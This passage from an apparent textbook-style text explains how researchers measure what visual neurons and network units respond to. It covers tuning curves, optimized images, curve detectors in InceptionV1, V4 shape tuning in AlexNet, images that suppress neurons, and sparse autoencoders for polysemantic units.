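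Staddon's argument applies even more directly to artificial networks than to animals, because a network's training set is a known collection of files, while nobody can list every object that gulls have met during their evolution. Training changes the weights only to reduce errors on those files. The training photographs contained no television static, so a "lion" unit that responded strongly to static would cause no errors, and training would not correct it. Peak shift also has a close counterpart in images that maximize a category's probability instead of its raw score. Such an image of a hartebeest must not look like an impala, just as the pigeons' favourite light lay away from the unrewarded one.

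The comparison is weaker because the two kinds of stimulus are measured by different responses. A peck or a chase is the act of a whole animal, and its strength depends on hunger, age and what the animal has just done. Tinbergen warned that a strongly motivated animal may respond to good and bad dummies alike. He also described a gull with a wooden egg of normal shape but intense red. The shape made the gull start to sit and the colour made it peck, so it did each in turn, and no single number could measure the egg's effect. An optimized image, by contrast, maximizes the activation of one unit or the firing of one site, and it may have no effect on the animal or network as a whole.

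Ethologists changed a few properties that they had chosen by hand, because they could not test a chick on many models. In Ross-Smith's main experiment, the chicks already pecked significantly less at the third model than at the first. A genetic search in IT tests about 700 images in an hour. Showing one chick that many models for 30 seconds each would take nearly six hours, and the chick would lose interest long before the end. XDream and gradient ascent adjust thousands of numbers at once, and the resulting image need not exaggerate any property of a natural stimulus. A giant egg differs from a normal one in size, but nobody can name what makes a patch of static activate a lion unit more strongly than a picture of a lion does.

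Animals sometimes prefer features outside their own natural range of variation. Female least auklets, small seabirds whose males have no crest, prefer males to which experimenters have added the crest of a related species. According to *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, Arctic tern chicks pecked less at a plain red beak, their parents' colour in the breeding season, than at one with a black tip, their parents' winter colour. Still, crests and black tips both occur naturally in some birds, and the experimenters could add or remove them one at a time.

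An experimenter could test whether an optimized image is an exaggeration in the ethologists' sense by starting with a natural image that strongly activates the unit, changing it into the optimized image in small steps, and recording the response at each step. If the response climbs steadily, the optimized image is a stronger version of something natural, like the caricatures. If the response falls and then rises again, the optimized image is at a separate peak, and the natural image may be a poor guide to what the unit responds to in the optimized one.

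## Measuring tuning curves on artificial units

A tuning curve plots a unit's response against one property of the stimulus, and physiologists have long described neurons this way. A series of images that changes step by step, such as one leading from a natural image to an optimized one, yields such a curve. Activation maximization finds only the highest point of a unit's response function, whereas a tuning curve shows how quickly the response falls away from a point. It can also show that changing some property has no effect.

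### The procedure

1. Choose a property, such as the orientation of a line, and a set of values for it.
2. Draw stimuli that differ only in that property.
3. Record the response to each.
4. Report the peak, which is the value that gives the largest response, and the width, usually the range over which the response stays above half its maximum.
5. Change something else, such as the contrast or position of the stimulus, and check whether the peak and the width stay the same.

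The two-input unit with weights $(3, 4)$ and threshold 2 shows how these numbers behave. Hold the norm of the input at 1 and vary only its angle $\theta$, so that $x = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The response is then

$$r(\theta) = \max(0,\ 5\cos(\theta - 53°) - 2).$$

The response peaks at 3 when the input is at 53 degrees, the same input $(0.6, 0.8)$ that gradient ascent found. It falls to half that value at 46 degrees on either side of the peak, so the tuning width is about 91 degrees. Halving the input's norm, and so its contrast, leaves the peak at 53 degrees but narrows the width to about 52 degrees. A width measured at one contrast therefore does not hold at the other.

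Step 1 is hardest when nobody knows what a neuron responds to. Oleskiw et al. (2014) name orientation and spatial frequency as the basic dimensions of form in V1, and say the equivalent dimensions for V4 are not yet firmly established. Experimenters have found V4 neurons selective for bar length, radial or concentric gratings, moderately complex shapes and the curvature of outlines.

### The V4 shape set in AlexNet

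Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor developed the curvature account in 2001. They drew 51 simple closed shapes, rotated each to as many as eight angles, and recorded the responses of 109 V4 neurons to the resulting 362 stimuli. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, presented the same 362 shapes, white on black, to AlexNet, which had been trained on photographs and never on such shapes. They tested the 22,096 units that are not copies of one another.

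Pasupathy and Connor's model describes a neuron as looking for one kind of curve at one place on the outline. Each stretch $j$ of a shape's outline has a curvature $c_j$, from $-1$ for a sharp notch to $1$ for a sharp point, and a direction $a_j$ from the centre of the shape. The predicted response is

$$R = k \max_j \left[ \exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_j-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right) \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_j-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right) \right].$$

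The two factors are tuning curves, one for curvature and one for direction, with peaks at $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$ and widths set by $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_a$. Unit 113 in AlexNet's second convolutional layer had $\mu_c = 1$, $\sigma_c = 0.39$, $\mu_a = 135°$ and $\sigma_a = 23°$, so it preferred a sharp point at the upper left. A shape with such a point scores 1 before scaling by $k$. A sharp point directly to the left, 45 degrees off, scores 0.15, and a gentle bulge of curvature 0.3 at the upper left scores 0.20. A shape with both also scores 0.20, since only the highest-scoring stretch counts.

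Pospisil and colleagues scored each unit by the correlation $r$ between its 362 responses and the predictions of the best-fitting version of the model. Unit 113 scored 0.78. After they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99 per cent of units scored below 0.07, so the model can't fit arbitrary responses. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14 per cent of units scored above 0.5, and none reached the top of the range found in the trained network or in V4.

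The share of units that match V4 depends on the score, and they gave no single percentage. On curvature alone, the model fitted the median unit in every layer from the second onwards somewhat better than it fitted the median V4 neuron, whose correlation was 0.48. But noise in the recordings lowers a neuron's correlation, and once they corrected for it, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer. The best V4 neuron also had a higher correlation than any unit.

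A V4 neuron's preference also survives when the shapes move within its receptive field. To measure this, let $p_i$ be the list of a unit's responses to all the shapes at position $i$. The score is

$$TI = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(p_i, p_j)}{\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{SD}(p_i)\,\mathrm{SD}(p_j)}.$$

The score is 1 if the responses at every position are scaled versions of one another and 0 if they are unrelated. A unit can therefore respond more weakly near the edge of its receptive field and still score 1, as long as it favours the same shapes there. Only AlexNet's four deepest layers had median scores near or above that of 39 V4 neurons from another study. Scores were much lower in the untrained network, which has the same convolutional design, so the design alone does not make a unit tolerant of shifts.

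The unit with the best combination of the two scores was in the next-to-last layer and had a correlation of 0.77 and a $TI$ of 0.91. The highest V4 values were 0.80 and 0.97, but these come from two different sets of neurons, so no recorded neuron is known to have had both. Of 100 units drawn at random from the best unit's layer, many scored higher than the average V4 neuron, but only a few came near the V4 maximum.

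#### What the photographs added

Unit 113 shows why the second score matters. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87 per cent of its maximum strength, but to an almost unrelated set of shapes. The photograph patches that excited it most contained lines at one orientation, whether or not the lines belonged to the edge of an object. The shapes with a point at the upper left had excited the unit because long edges at that orientation led up to the point, so the curvature model had fitted it well even though it was a line detector.

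The middle layers held better candidates, including one unit that responded most to the rounded lower edges of light objects, mainly dogs' paws, and another that responded most to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. In the deepest layers, units that fitted the curvature model well responded to rabbit-like ears, golf balls or red foxes. Pospisil and colleagues took the ten units in each of seven layers that best matched the V4 pattern and compared each unit's responses to its best photograph and its best shape. The response to the photograph was about twice as large in the second to fourth layers, four to five times in the sixth and seventh, and more than eight times in the last. Only two of these 70 units responded more to a shape than to any of 50,000 photographs. Both were circle detectors that responded most to the large circle.

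A tuning curve for a deep unit can therefore be accurate and still describe only its weak responses. The curve's peak is the unit's strongest response to any of 362 silhouettes, and a photograph that adds the right fur and background excites the unit far more.

Pospisil and colleagues also asked whether a single AlexNet unit could serve as a model of a V4 neuron. They searched all 22,096 units for the one that best predicted each neuron's responses and tested the predictions on held-out responses. The curvature model did better for 56 of the 109 neurons and the AlexNet unit for 53, but the difference was significant for only 21 neurons, split 11 to 10. An advantage of the units is that they take any image as input, whereas the curvature model needs curvatures measured beforehand.

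### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose a property more easily because optimized images suggested it. They studied ten units in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Activation maximization on these units always produced a curve, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded differences between the images. They then used tuning curves to test whether each unit detects curves at its own orientation.

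They first rotated natural images and recorded all ten units. Each unit's response formed a smooth bump around its preferred orientation, and where one unit's response fell, another's rose. Photographs don't come with a measured radius or orientation, so they also drew curves on a computer and varied both. Some of these drawings raised a unit's activation 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset.

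Plotting the response against orientation and radius together produced a triangle, because the units responded to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter. Cammarata and colleagues explain that a tight curve contains many directions, a nearly straight line contains one, and a circle contains all of them. So the width of these units' orientation tuning curves depends on the radius at which they are measured, just as the width for the two-input unit depended on contrast.

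The triangles also had thin streaks where barely visible changes in the drawing changed the activation by several standard deviations. A tuning curve with coarse steps would miss these streaks. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that the detectors are fragile, and suspect that far worse cases exist among all possible images, since they varied only two properties.

Filling in or colouring the curves made little difference to the units' responses. Replacing the curves with angles gave weaker responses, which were strongest when both arms of the angle lay roughly along the unit's preferred curve. The response grew as the corner was rounded in steps, which is good evidence that the units respond to curvature and not to any shape with an edge at the right orientation.

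Radial tuning curves make it possible to compare whole families of units. They wrap the orientation axis around a circle, so that the distance from the centre shows the activation. The ten curve units in 3b together cover most orientations, but their radial plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where no unit responds strongly. Curve units in the layer before 3b also respond weakly to curves turned 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, while those in 3b don't.

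Later articles from the same project applied tuning curves to other kinds of units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond where fine detail meets coarse detail. These units often respond at the edges of objects, but also at changes in detail where there is no edge.

#### Checking against hand-labelled photographs

A unit that responds to drawn curves might still respond mostly to other things in photographs. To check this, Nick Cammarata sampled images from across the activation range of one unit, number 379, and sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. His four groups were curves at the unit's orientation, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The groups separated clearly by activation, with curves at the unit's orientation at the top.

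Unit 379 is active for only about 11 per cent of image patches, and strongly active for very few of them. The researchers therefore weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. If 1 per cent of patches gave an activation of 10 and 10 per cent gave 0.5, the strong activations would contribute 0.1 to the unit's average and the weak ones 0.05. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's average activation.

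That leaves 45 per cent for images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. He and his colleagues attribute much of it to labelling errors. When they visualized which units in the layer below had caused an activation, they saw faint curves that he had missed, partly because hours of looking at curves had given him afterimages. They may be right, but they are using the network's own activity to correct the human labels that were supposed to check it. Labels for the same images from a second person who did not know the hypothesis would be stronger evidence. The researchers also did not estimate the share of all curves that the unit detects, because labelling errors among the many weak responses would overwhelm the estimate.

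#### A copy built by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of curve detectors by building some without training. Chris Olah set the weights of a small network by hand, using ideas about how line detectors combine into curve detectors, and Cammarata extended the network. They then measured how the hand-built units and the trained ones responded to the same synthetic curves, and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations.

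The hand-built units lacked the originals' tolerance for colour and texture, so two units can have nearly the same tuning curves for orientation and radius but behave differently on photographs. The similarity in tuning is still strong evidence about how InceptionV1 computes a curve's shape, because the hand-set weights could easily have failed to produce curve detectors.

#### Filling the gaps

Work in 2020 partly explained the gaps at the top of the radial plot by showing that InceptionV1 also has units that respond to curves at two very different orientations, which help cover the missing angles. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing detectors in combinations of units. She trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of 3b where the curve units are concentrated, and measured the resulting features with the same synthetic curves and radial plots.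 Some features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations that no single unit covered.

Gorton also split one of the double-curve units into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features at once. As the penalty increased, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

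Gorton calls her paper a very early report, and she chose its examples rather than sampling them. Still, they show that a layer can represent a feature even when none of its individual units is tuned to it. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies similar tools to the same network, but studies how features are divided among its parallel branches.

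### Tuning curves around an optimized image

Network units with measured tuning can help to describe images evolved to excite real neurons. Rose and colleagues selected 249 units in a late layer of AlexNet that preferred curved striped patches to straight ones, then showed them images evolved for neurons in monkeys. For one monkey, the units' average standardized response was 0.10 to images from V4, 0.02 to those from IT and −0.12 to those from V1/V2. This order fits the idea that V4 favours curves, though the differences are small.

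An experimenter can also measure the neuron's tuning curves starting from the optimized image. The cartoon and caricature experiments had found face neurons with ramp-shaped tuning, whose responses rose towards the end of the range. But Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, found smooth, bell-shaped tuning around evolved images. They regard every classic tuning curve as a slice through one landscape of the neuron's responses to all possible images. In that view, the same neuron can produce both shapes.

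In the 2026 experiments, Wang and Ponce tested this after their searches with BigGAN. They averaged the codes of the last generation to get an end point $z^*$ and measured

$$r(\alpha) = f(G(z^* + \alpha v)),$$

where $G$ is the generator, $f$ the neuron's response, $v$ a direction in the space of codes and $\alpha$ the distance moved along it. No experimenter has to name the property that $v$ changes.

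1. They found the directions that alter the picture most. For a small change $\delta$ in the code, the difference between the two pictures, as another network measures it, is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$ for some matrix $H$. The eigenvectors of $H$ are directions at right angles to one another, and the largest eigenvalues mark the greatest changes.
2. They took ten directions from the category half of the code and ten from the other half.
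3. Equal steps in the code can change the picture by very different amounts, so a program adjusted $\alpha$ until the picture had changed by a set amount. This gave nine pictures along each direction, with the end point in the middle.
4. The monkey saw each picture five to seven times. The middle picture appeared far more often, but its repetition did not tire the neurons: in 37 sessions, only three channels showed a trend, and all three responses rose slightly.

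Near $z^*$, the curve is approximately

$$r(\alpha) \approx r(0) + \alpha\, r'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, r''(0).$$

At a peak, the slope $r'(0)$ is zero and the curve bends down on both sides, forming a bell. On the side of a peak, the slope dominates and the curve looks like a ramp. Suppose that a neuron's response along some direction is $e^{-x^2/0.18}$, with its peak at $x = 0$, and that the experiment covers 0.4 on either side of where the search stopped. If the search stopped at the peak, the measured response rises from 0.41 to 1 and falls back to 0.41. If it stopped at $x = -0.5$, the same neuron's response rises from 0.01 to 0.95 and looks like a ramp.

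Wang and Ponce divided the results by whether the search had strongly raised the firing rate. They called a direction modulated if the response varied significantly along it ($P < 0.01$).

| | After a successful search | After an unsuccessful search |
|---|---|---|
| Directions tested | 660 | 436 |
| Modulated | 342 (52%) | 103 (24%) |
| Bell-shaped, of those modulated | 178 (52%) | 26 (25%) |
| Ramp-shaped, of those modulated | 41 (12%) | 37 (36%) |
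| Neither | 123 (36%) | 40 (39%) |

The peaks also lay closer to the end point after successful searches, as the landscape view predicts, but the two columns come from different recordings. Some neurons whose searches failed may have no peak among BigGAN's pictures, and would then give ramps wherever the search stopped. Following a ramp uphill with more pictures would show whether it ends in a peak.

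Tuning curves around an optimized image show how much each of its properties matters to the neuron. A narrow bell means that the property has to stay close to its value in the image for the neuron to respond strongly, and a broad one means that it matters less. Nearly half the directions around successful end points had no significant effect. Some of these are probably real invariances, such as a change of pose that the neuron ignores, but others may have effects too weak to detect with only five to seven presentations per image. Even a bell along each of twenty directions doesn't rule out a higher peak elsewhere, for a very different image.

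### Properties that nobody varied

A tuning curve covers only the properties that the experimenter varied. Pasupathy and Connor's shapes differ only in outline, and Pospisil and colleagues assume that they would have found more units that prefer dark objects if they had also shown the shapes in black on white. Silhouettes also cannot reveal a preference for texture or colour, although both matter in the images that excite V4 neurons most, according to *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*.

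A clean tuning curve can be misleading, as it was for one unit in the layer after 3b. On synthetic curves, the unit looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling weaker responses at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans at an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it detects tilted circles in three dimensions. The synthetic curves were flat drawings that varied in orientation and radius, but not in depth tilt.

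Optimized images can reveal such a missing property because they can vary along more than two or three dimensions. The images for the curve units all had short lines at right angles to the curve, which Cammarata and colleagues call combing. They had not been looking for it. It may come from wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, from fur, or from a convenient way of wiring a curve detector, but they could not tell which. Measuring the units' responses to curves drawn with and without the short lines would at least show how much the lines add.

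Testing every combination of properties is rarely possible. Nine steps along each of six properties make 531,441 images. A network can process that many, but a monkey that sees four pictures a second would need about 37 hours to see each one once. With Wang and Ponce's directions, researchers don't have to guess the properties in advance, but the resulting curves are harder to describe in words and cover only images that BigGAN can generate.

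## Units with many preferred images, and images that suppress them

A simple cell and a complex cell tuned to the same orientation can have the same preferred image, a Gabor patch. They differ in how much it matters where the stripes fall within the patch, which researchers call its phase. Let $\varphi$ be the difference between the patch's phase and the one that suits the simple cell best. The simple cell's response is proportional to $\max(0, \cos\varphi)$, so it drops to zero once the stripes have moved by a quarter of a cycle. The usual model of a complex cell, the energy model, squares the outputs of two filters whose phases are 90 degrees apart and adds them, which gives

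$$\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi = 1$$

at every phase. Its response has a ridge, a continuous line of images that excite the cell equally well, and any one image from the ridge hides the rest.

On a perfectly level ridge, searches from different random starts would stop at different phases, which would alert the researcher to the ridge. Real ridges are probably not level. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell adds up the responses of simple cells with different phases, and unless these balance exactly, one phase produces a slightly stronger response. If the response at phase $\varphi$ is $0.9 + 0.1\cos\varphi$, it never falls below 0.8, but almost every search ends at $\varphi = 0$ and returns a single Gabor patch, just as it would for a simple cell. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*,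 confirmed this on a simulated cell of this kind, where four of the six images they optimized had the same phase.

### Asking for several different images

One way to find a unit's different preferred images is to start the search from different kinds of picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, ran the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a category through CaffeNet and recorded each one's activations in a late layer. They reduced each photograph's activations to two numbers, so that similar photographs lay close together, and divided the photographs into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre and started gradient ascent from the blurry result.

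For the "bell pepper" unit, one starting point led to a single red pepper on a white background, and others led to groups of red peppers, yellow peppers and green peppers on the plant. The images for the "grocery store" unit showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop. No single picture could combine these sensibly, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that earlier optimized images had odd colours and scattered fragments because the search combined several kinds of picture in one image.

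The search does not always stay near its starting point. When it started from a stuffed pepper, it produced a whole pepper. For one hidden unit, starting images that resembled a white photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog. The unit may have no separate response to photocopiers and trucks, or the search may have moved to an image that was easier to reach. The researcher also has to choose the number of clusters, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open how to find the right number.

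Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, instead optimized several images together and rewarded differences between them. For each image they computed a matrix $G$ with entries

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p A_i(p)\,A_j(p),$$

where $A_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. An entry is large if two channels are active in the same places, so the matrix describes the image's texture. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between the matrices, added up over all pairs of images:

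$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a \rVert\,\lVert G_b \rVert}.$$

A single optimized image for one unit in InceptionV1 had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all of them looked like fur. Photographs confirmed that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

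Rewarding the images for being different from each other can also add features unrelated to the unit, and the images may not divide as a person would divide them. For example, the images for a unit that responds to balls did not separate footballs from golf and tennis balls. The matrix also ignores position, because it sums over $p$. Moving a set of stripes sideways hardly changes it, so this term gives little reward for covering the different phases that a complex cell responds to.

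Cadena and colleagues measured differences position by position, and maximized

$$\sum_{i} f(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $P(x_i)$ is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, and $d$ is the distance between two images' activations in the layer below the unit. They used the smallest distance because the average can be the same whether the images cover the ridge or cluster at a few points on it. For example, three images at one phase and three at the opposite phase are 108 degrees apart on average, and so are six images at evenly spaced phases. But the smallest gap is 0 degrees in the first case and 60 in the second.

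They raised $\lambda$ in steps and kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above a threshold. The threshold was 80 per cent of the maximum for the simulated complex cell and 90 per cent for units in VGG-19. For the simulated cell, this produced patches at evenly spaced phases. In one layer of VGG-19, they could increase the smallest distance at least twofold, and for some units a hundredfold, while losing at most a tenth of the activation. Units in a network with random weights tolerated much less variety, so the trained units had learned their invariances.

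Some VGG-19 units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid on a lighter background, wherever it appeared. Others responded only to a shape in a fixed place, but its colour and size could vary. ResNet-50 had far fewer texture units in its early layers, although it was also trained on ImageNet and classifies images about as accurately.

Cadena and colleagues also maximized the average response over every position in a larger image, much as researchers do to visualize a whole channel. For one unit tuned to a circular pattern in the top right of its receptive field, the result looked like a field of oriented edges. Because the image had to excite the unit at every position, it could not show that the unit preferred the pattern in one part of its receptive field.

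Finally, they applied the method to a three-layer network fitted to recordings from monkey V1. They found some cells that needed a specific phase and others that responded to any phase, and concluded that V1 cells probably have no other major invariances. That conclusion depends on the model, which may miss an invariance that the neurons have.

### Neurons with a fixed part and a variable part

Recordings from mouse V1 did reveal another invariance. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a search for 20 images per neuron, which the researchers call varied exciting inputs (VEIs). They started from 20 copies of the neuron's MEI with different noise added, and minimized

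$$L = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i} \max\!\left(0.85 - \frac{r_i}{r_{\mathrm{MEI}}},\, 0\right) - \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j),$$

where $r_i$ is the digital twin's predicted response to image $i$ and $d$ is the distance in pixels. Once an image reaches 85 per cent of the predicted response to the MEI, the first term is zero, so further steps only make the images more different. A search that starts from the MEI might miss a separate peak, but starting from pure noise gave similar sets.

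The researchers then tested the images on the same neurons. For 500 neurons in eight mice, the 20 images evoked on average 75 ± 3 per cent of the response to the MEI. This was significantly below the predicted 85 per cent but still strong, given that the program had made the images as different from one another as it could. The researchers had picked neurons whose image sets were varied, so the figure does not describe a typical neuron, though a smaller test on randomly chosen neurons supported the main findings. The images also evoked distinguishable activity across the V1 population. A classifier using only that activity could tell two VEIs for the same neuron apart about 80 per cent of the time.

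Some neurons had 20 nearly identical images, as a simple cell would, and a few had the same stripes at different phases, as a complex cell would. Many others needed a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field but responded to almost any crop from a particular texture in the other part. The researchers call these neurons bipartite. To test this description, they built new images from it and compared them with the VEIs.

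| Images shown to the mice | Response as a share of the response to the VEIs |
|---|---|
| MEI with random changes, closer to the MEI than the VEIs are | 55% |
| Natural image patches, also closer to the MEI | 63% |
| Crops of one texture across the whole receptive field | 31% |
| Fixed part copied from the MEI, texture crops in the other part | 86% |

The first two rows show that a neuron tolerates some changes much better than others, so the VEIs don't excite it merely because they resemble the MEI. The last two show that most of these neurons tolerate a shifted texture in only part of the receptive field. Removing that part from the MEI cut the response to 33 per cent, while removing the fixed part cut it to 74 per cent. The MEI alone doesn't show that the texture can shift, because it contains just one crop of the texture, which looks as definite as the fixed pattern next to it.

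In about three quarters of the neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. These neurons resemble the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, and the researchers suggest that they help find the edges of objects. Their evidence is a prediction from the digital twin. When they replaced the birds and backgrounds in photographs with gratings, the twin predicted that 99.1 per cent of 1,200 neurons would respond most to a crop containing a boundary.

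### Images that suppress a neuron

A set of exciting images still leaves out the low end of a neuron's range. Suppose one neuron fires 2 spikes per second while the monkey looks at a grey screen, and another fires 20. No image can lower the first neuron's rate by more than 2, so it can signal very little by firing less, but an image that lowers the second neuron's rate to 5 is as informative as one that raises it to 35. A least exciting input (LEI) is the image that a digital twin predicts will suppress a neuron most. Researchers compute it by gradient descent instead of ascent.

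*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports LEIs for neurons in macaque V1 and V4. The researchers recorded spikes from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while monkeys looked at natural images, and measured each neuron's baseline firing rate while the screen was grey. They fitted a digital twin to each neuron and kept the twins that predicted responses to new images well. This left 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, so the V4 findings cover about half of the neurons recorded there.

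They used the models to predict each neuron's responses to 1.2 million photographs. They called a neuron sparse if a few photographs evoked far stronger responses than the rest, and non-sparse if the responses were spread more evenly. Of the 205 V4 neurons, 168 were non-sparse. These neurons tended to have higher baselines and fired both above and below them.

The non-sparse neurons' LEIs had as much structure as their MEIs. In V1 the two differed in orientation, in the width or position of the stripes, or in texture, and in V4 they differed in contours, colours or surfaces. The ten photographs with the lowest predicted responses for each neuron also resembled one another more than random photographs did. By contrast, a simulated simple cell's least effective images were its preferred stripes with the phase shifted, and a simulated complex cell's least effective images had nothing in common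 with one another. The researchers found no consistent relation between what excites a neuron and what suppresses it, so a neuron's MEI was not enough to work out its LEI.

The recordings support part of this. The researchers checked each neuron's recorded response to the test photograph that the model ranked lowest. In non-sparse neurons, this response was usually among the lowest and below the baseline. In sparse neurons, the model's predictions did not identify the weakest photograph, because nearly all the responses were close to the baseline. The researchers tested the computed LEIs and the extreme photographs from the large collection only on models, which is a weaker check. Independently trained models also predicted that these images were suppressive, and the one for V4 had a different architecture. But these models were trained on recordings of the same neurons, so they could share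 errors with the original models.

The researchers also asked whether a neuron's most and least activating images are enough to predict its responses to other images. Using a network trained to match human judgements of similarity, they measured how similar each of about 200,000 images was to those two images. A linear combination of the two similarities explained 23% of the variance in the responses of non-sparse V4 neurons and 13% for sparse ones. When they used random images in place of both, the figures fell to 4% and 2%. Replacing only the least activating image lowered the figure for non-sparse neurons but made little difference for sparse ones.

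All of these responses are model predictions, not recordings. The two similarities explain only 23% of the variance in V4 responses, too little to support the researchers' claim that they approximate those responses well. The comparison between the two groups is more convincing. For neurons that have room to fire below their baseline, the exciting and suppressing images together describe the responses better than the exciting image alone.

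### Units that respond to unrelated things

Most network units output zero instead of a negative number, so their output doesn't show how strongly an image suppresses them. Some units respond strongly to several distinct kinds of image. With the diversity term, *Feature Visualization* shows a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The "grocery store" unit also responds to very different pictures, but those pictures share a category, while foxes and cars have no obvious connection.

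It can be hard to tell whether a unit is polysemantic. Nguyen and colleagues found a unit in a late hidden layer whose optimized image seemed to merge a turtle with a scuba diver. Its 15 top-activating photographs also included whales and sharks. The unit may detect "something underwater", or it may respond separately to several animals and divers. They tried deconvolution and a related method, but neither showed which explanation was correct.

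A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. A network may need to detect more features than a layer has units, so it represents each feature as a pattern of activity across several units and lets the patterns overlap. For example, four units can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair:

- Cat faces activate units 1 and 2.
- Car bodies activate units 1 and 3.
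- Golf balls activate units 1 and 4.
- Three other features activate units 2 and 3, units 2 and 4, and units 3 and 4.

Unit 1 gives the same activation for cats, cars and golf balls, so its optimized image may show any of them, or all three at once. The combination $a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - a_4$ is 2 for a cat face, 0 for cars, golf balls and two of the other features, and −2 for the last one, so maximizing it would produce a cat. The arrangement fails if too many features appear together. A cat face with the feature on units 3 and 4 activates all four units equally, as does a car body with the feature on units 2 and 4, so the activations don't distinguish the two pairs. Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together.

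A combination of units is a direction in activation space, where each unit's activation is one coordinate. Activation maximization works for any direction $v$ by maximizing $v \cdot a(x)$, where $a(x)$ lists the layer's activations for image $x$. A single unit is the case where $v$ has a 1 for that unit and 0 elsewhere. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, for example, added the unit for "black and white" to the one for "mosaic" and got a black-and-white mosaic. They found that random directions also often produced meaningful images, but less often than single units did, and said they had almost no idea how to choose good directions.

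Sparse autoencoders learn directions from the network's activations. In the usual design, the autoencoder turns the activations $a$ into a longer list of features $z$, with

$$z_j = \max(0,\ e_j \cdot a + b_j),$$

and then uses another matrix $D$ to rebuild the activations as $Dz$. Training minimizes

$$\lVert a - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second favours explanations with few active features. Suppose every column of $D$ has length 1. In the four-unit example, the autoencoder could describe a cat face with one feature for unit 1 and another for unit 2, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature for the pattern $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ incurs a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$, so the penalty favours a feature for cats over a copy of the original units. After training, a researcher maximizes $z_j$ instead of a unit's activation,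 and the gradient passes through $e_j$ back to the image.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) applied activation maximization to sparse autoencoder features in ResNet-18, a classifier fine-tuned on ten ImageNet categories (Imagenette). Flovik trained the autoencoder, a linear version that allows negative features, on the last pooling layer and looked for the features that each category activated most strongly. For the main "golf ball" feature, the optimized image began as noise, then developed circular shapes, and ended with objects that had the surface of a golf ball. This is a mild test because each category had one dominant feature, so maximizing the "golf ball" output unit would probably have produced a similar image.

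The photographs that most activated another feature showed tower-like shapes in both churches and petrol pumps. The feature can look polysemantic because the photographs come from two categories. Flovik then changed the classifier's weights to weaken the feature's influence. Accuracy on petrol pumps fell, but accuracy on churches hardly changed, presumably because the network can also recognize churches by their steeples and stained glass. This experiment tested whether the network relies on the feature, whereas an optimized image shows only what activates it.

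Yamauchi and colleagues found with a ResNet-50 that autoencoder features do not always describe a layer better than its units, and Gorton found that her curve features depended on the strength of the penalty. Finding a better direction also does not solve the problem of suppression. When Flovik weakened the tower feature, accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which suggests that the network uses towers as evidence against chain saws. Maximizing the feature would produce a tower without revealing this effect.

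## Whether the strongest response shows what a unit ordinarily does

Take two units that each receive a single number $x$, and suppose that the values of $x$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let their activations be

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 10(x - 0.9)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = x.$$

Both units reach their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so activation maximization gives the same preferred stimulus for both. But $f$ is zero for 90 per cent of inputs and has an average activation of 0.05, while $g$ is active for almost all inputs and averages 0.5. Inputs above 0.9 account for all of $f$'s activity but only 19 per cent of $g$'s. The preferred stimulus therefore describes $f$'s behaviour fairly well but $g$'s poorly.

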